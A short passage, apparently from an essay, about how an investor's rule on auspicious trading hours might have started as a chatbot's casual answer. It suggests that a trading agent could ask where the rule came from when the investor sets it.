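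An investor's rule about auspicious hours could therefore have started as a chatbot's answer to a casual question. A trading agent would receive it as an ordinary instruction, perhaps from someone who now believes it firmly, and the wording wouldn't show where it came from. If the agent asks about the rule when the investor sets it, it could also ask where they heard of it. An investor who got the hours from a chatbot last week may be glad to learn that another chatbot would have given different ones.
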